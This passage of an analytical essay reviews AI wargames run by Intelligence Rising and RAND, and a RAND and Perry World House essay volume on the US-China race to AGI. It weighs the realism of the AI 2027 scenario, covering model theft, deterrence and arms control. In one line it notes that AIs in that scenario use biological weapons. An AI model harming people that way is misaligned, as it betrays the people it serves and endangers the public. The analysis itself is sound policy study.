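People who already worried about AI were probably overrepresented in Intelligence Rising, as they were in the workshop polls on theft. Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Their background made their technical choices more realistic, but few had experience of how governments make decisions in a crisis.

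RAND recruited more people with that experience, though they were still a minority in Robot Insurgency. Of the 50 players across its four runs, seven were current or former senior government decision-makers, 10 were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. One run had only officials and another had only one official, so averages across the four could hide differences between the groups.

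Other governments have begun to take part in similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In Canada, a full-day exercise in 2025 brought together people from government, universities and business. The resulting report, CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to prepare now for the hardest scenarios because they are becoming more plausible and could happen soon.

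The lack of Chinese players is a more serious problem. None of the in-person Intelligence Rising games took place in China, and RAND's players advise only the American president. The Intelligence Rising facilitators found that China's leaders in the games reduced risk more consistently than America's, but this mostly reflects how Western players imagined them. American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other, and they are unlikely to be better at playing a Chinese General Secretary.

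The games are therefore better evidence about how American and European experts would respond to a supposed Chinese threat than about whether China would steal, attack or negotiate.

### The Perry World House and RAND volume

In September 2025, RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, published the essay collection on the AGI race that includes the chapters by Fearon, Mueller and others discussed above. The essays evaluate the assumptions behind the race rather than the plot of one scenario.

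| Author | Main danger | What it means for the race scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Kreps | A long period in which rivals misjudge each other's progress | A fast race could be safer if both sides can follow it |
| Miles Brundage | Competition that leads companies and countries to cut corners | A fast race is dangerous, and 2027 is a realistic date |
| James Fearon | Small groups with weapons of mass destruction, and mass subversion | A lead in AI would not make it safe to invade a nuclear power |
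| Karl Mueller | Leaders who act on false beliefs about AGI | A country might attack a project that could never have disarmed it |
| Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe | Military AI that looks the same as civilian AI | A treaty would be very hard to check |

The sharpest disagreement in Kreps and colleagues' volume is about speed. Kreps points to the repeated crises between 1945 and 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions. She hopes that AGI could help governments forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. Her argument that speed could be reassuring requires governments to know roughly how well their rivals' models perform and how much compute they use. The race in *AI 2027* is fast but secret, so it doesn't meet that condition. Kreps doesn't expect full AGI for 15 to 30 years.

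Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. He worries about automated weapons starting a war before people can intervene, and about a country attacking because it thinks its nuclear deterrent will soon be useless. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and doctrines, while AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

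Brundage also suggests that the United States and China might both benefit if both protected their models well, just as each prefers the other to have secure control of its nuclear weapons. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, each side treats the other's weak security as an opportunity.

Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AGI project: make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something that makes peace more attractive. These methods can conflict. Hiding a data center makes it harder to hit but also creates the uncertainty that Kreps fears. Threats work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, a problem RAND's players also faced.

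A RAND exercise also addressed Fearon's concern about small groups. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten sessions with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *AI 2027* may understate the danger from biological weapons before 2030, because in that scenario they become decisive only when the AIs use them that year.

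The authors broadly agree that traditional arms control would work badly for AGI. Brundage and Mueller both think even exaggerated fear of a rival's AI could cause a war. Brundage's common safety standards would need a way to make countries and companies take part, and Vaynman and Volpe's proposed cartel might provide one. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join to win government business and avoid being shut out of valuable markets.

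### Judgments of *AI 2027* as a whole

Detailed public reviews of *AI 2027* by people with careers in government, intelligence or the military are scarce. The AI Futures Project thanks many people for commenting on drafts, including Brundage and Matt Chessen, who co-wrote RAND's exercise reports, but that doesn't show they agreed with the result.

Inference Magazine, a publication about AI, makes an objection close to Fearon's in its review of *AI 2027*. The review calls the race ending "extremely unrealistic" because American leaders in it celebrate the prospect of defeating China. It argues that great powers fear anything that could undermine nuclear deterrence, so both countries would want to check each other's abilities and have their own checked. The review finds the scenario less frightening because the scenario's disasters depend on irresponsible leaders.

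The games support only part of this objection. Losing teams in Intelligence Rising did react to the threat, often with force, but their fear didn't reliably stop the leading team. RAND's players show that some advisers would see the danger and argue for a deal. A unanimously jubilant committee therefore seems unlikely, but a president could plausibly still side with the advisers who favored racing.

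The review also calls it unlikely that American allies would stay unaware of AI progress for so long. Companies have to sell good models to pay for their research, so other governments would have a fair idea of what AI could do. This is a good argument against complete surprise, but a company can sell one model while keeping a much stronger one for its own use.

Specialists who disagree about the endings mostly accept the scenario's assumption that AI companies are poorly protected. Brundage cites RAND's finding that the companies are years away from reliably stopping skilled state attackers, and theft came up constantly in Intelligence Rising. The assumption of a decisive military advantage has much less support. Fearon rejects it for a war between nuclear powers, and RAND's players wanted the government to find out whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

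Security specialists also tend to rely less on a date for AGI than AI researchers do. *AI 2027* needs a particular date because the theft, lag and research speed-ups in its scenario depend on one another. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines how AGI would affect US-China competition without judging whether or when it will arrive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race, whatever course AI takes. They recommend more resilient AI infrastructure and ways to counter an adversary's AI weapons.

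That approach is useful even if the forecasts are wrong, but it can understate how little time there may be. A ten-year plan to make infrastructure more resilient would do little good if Brundage is right about 2027.
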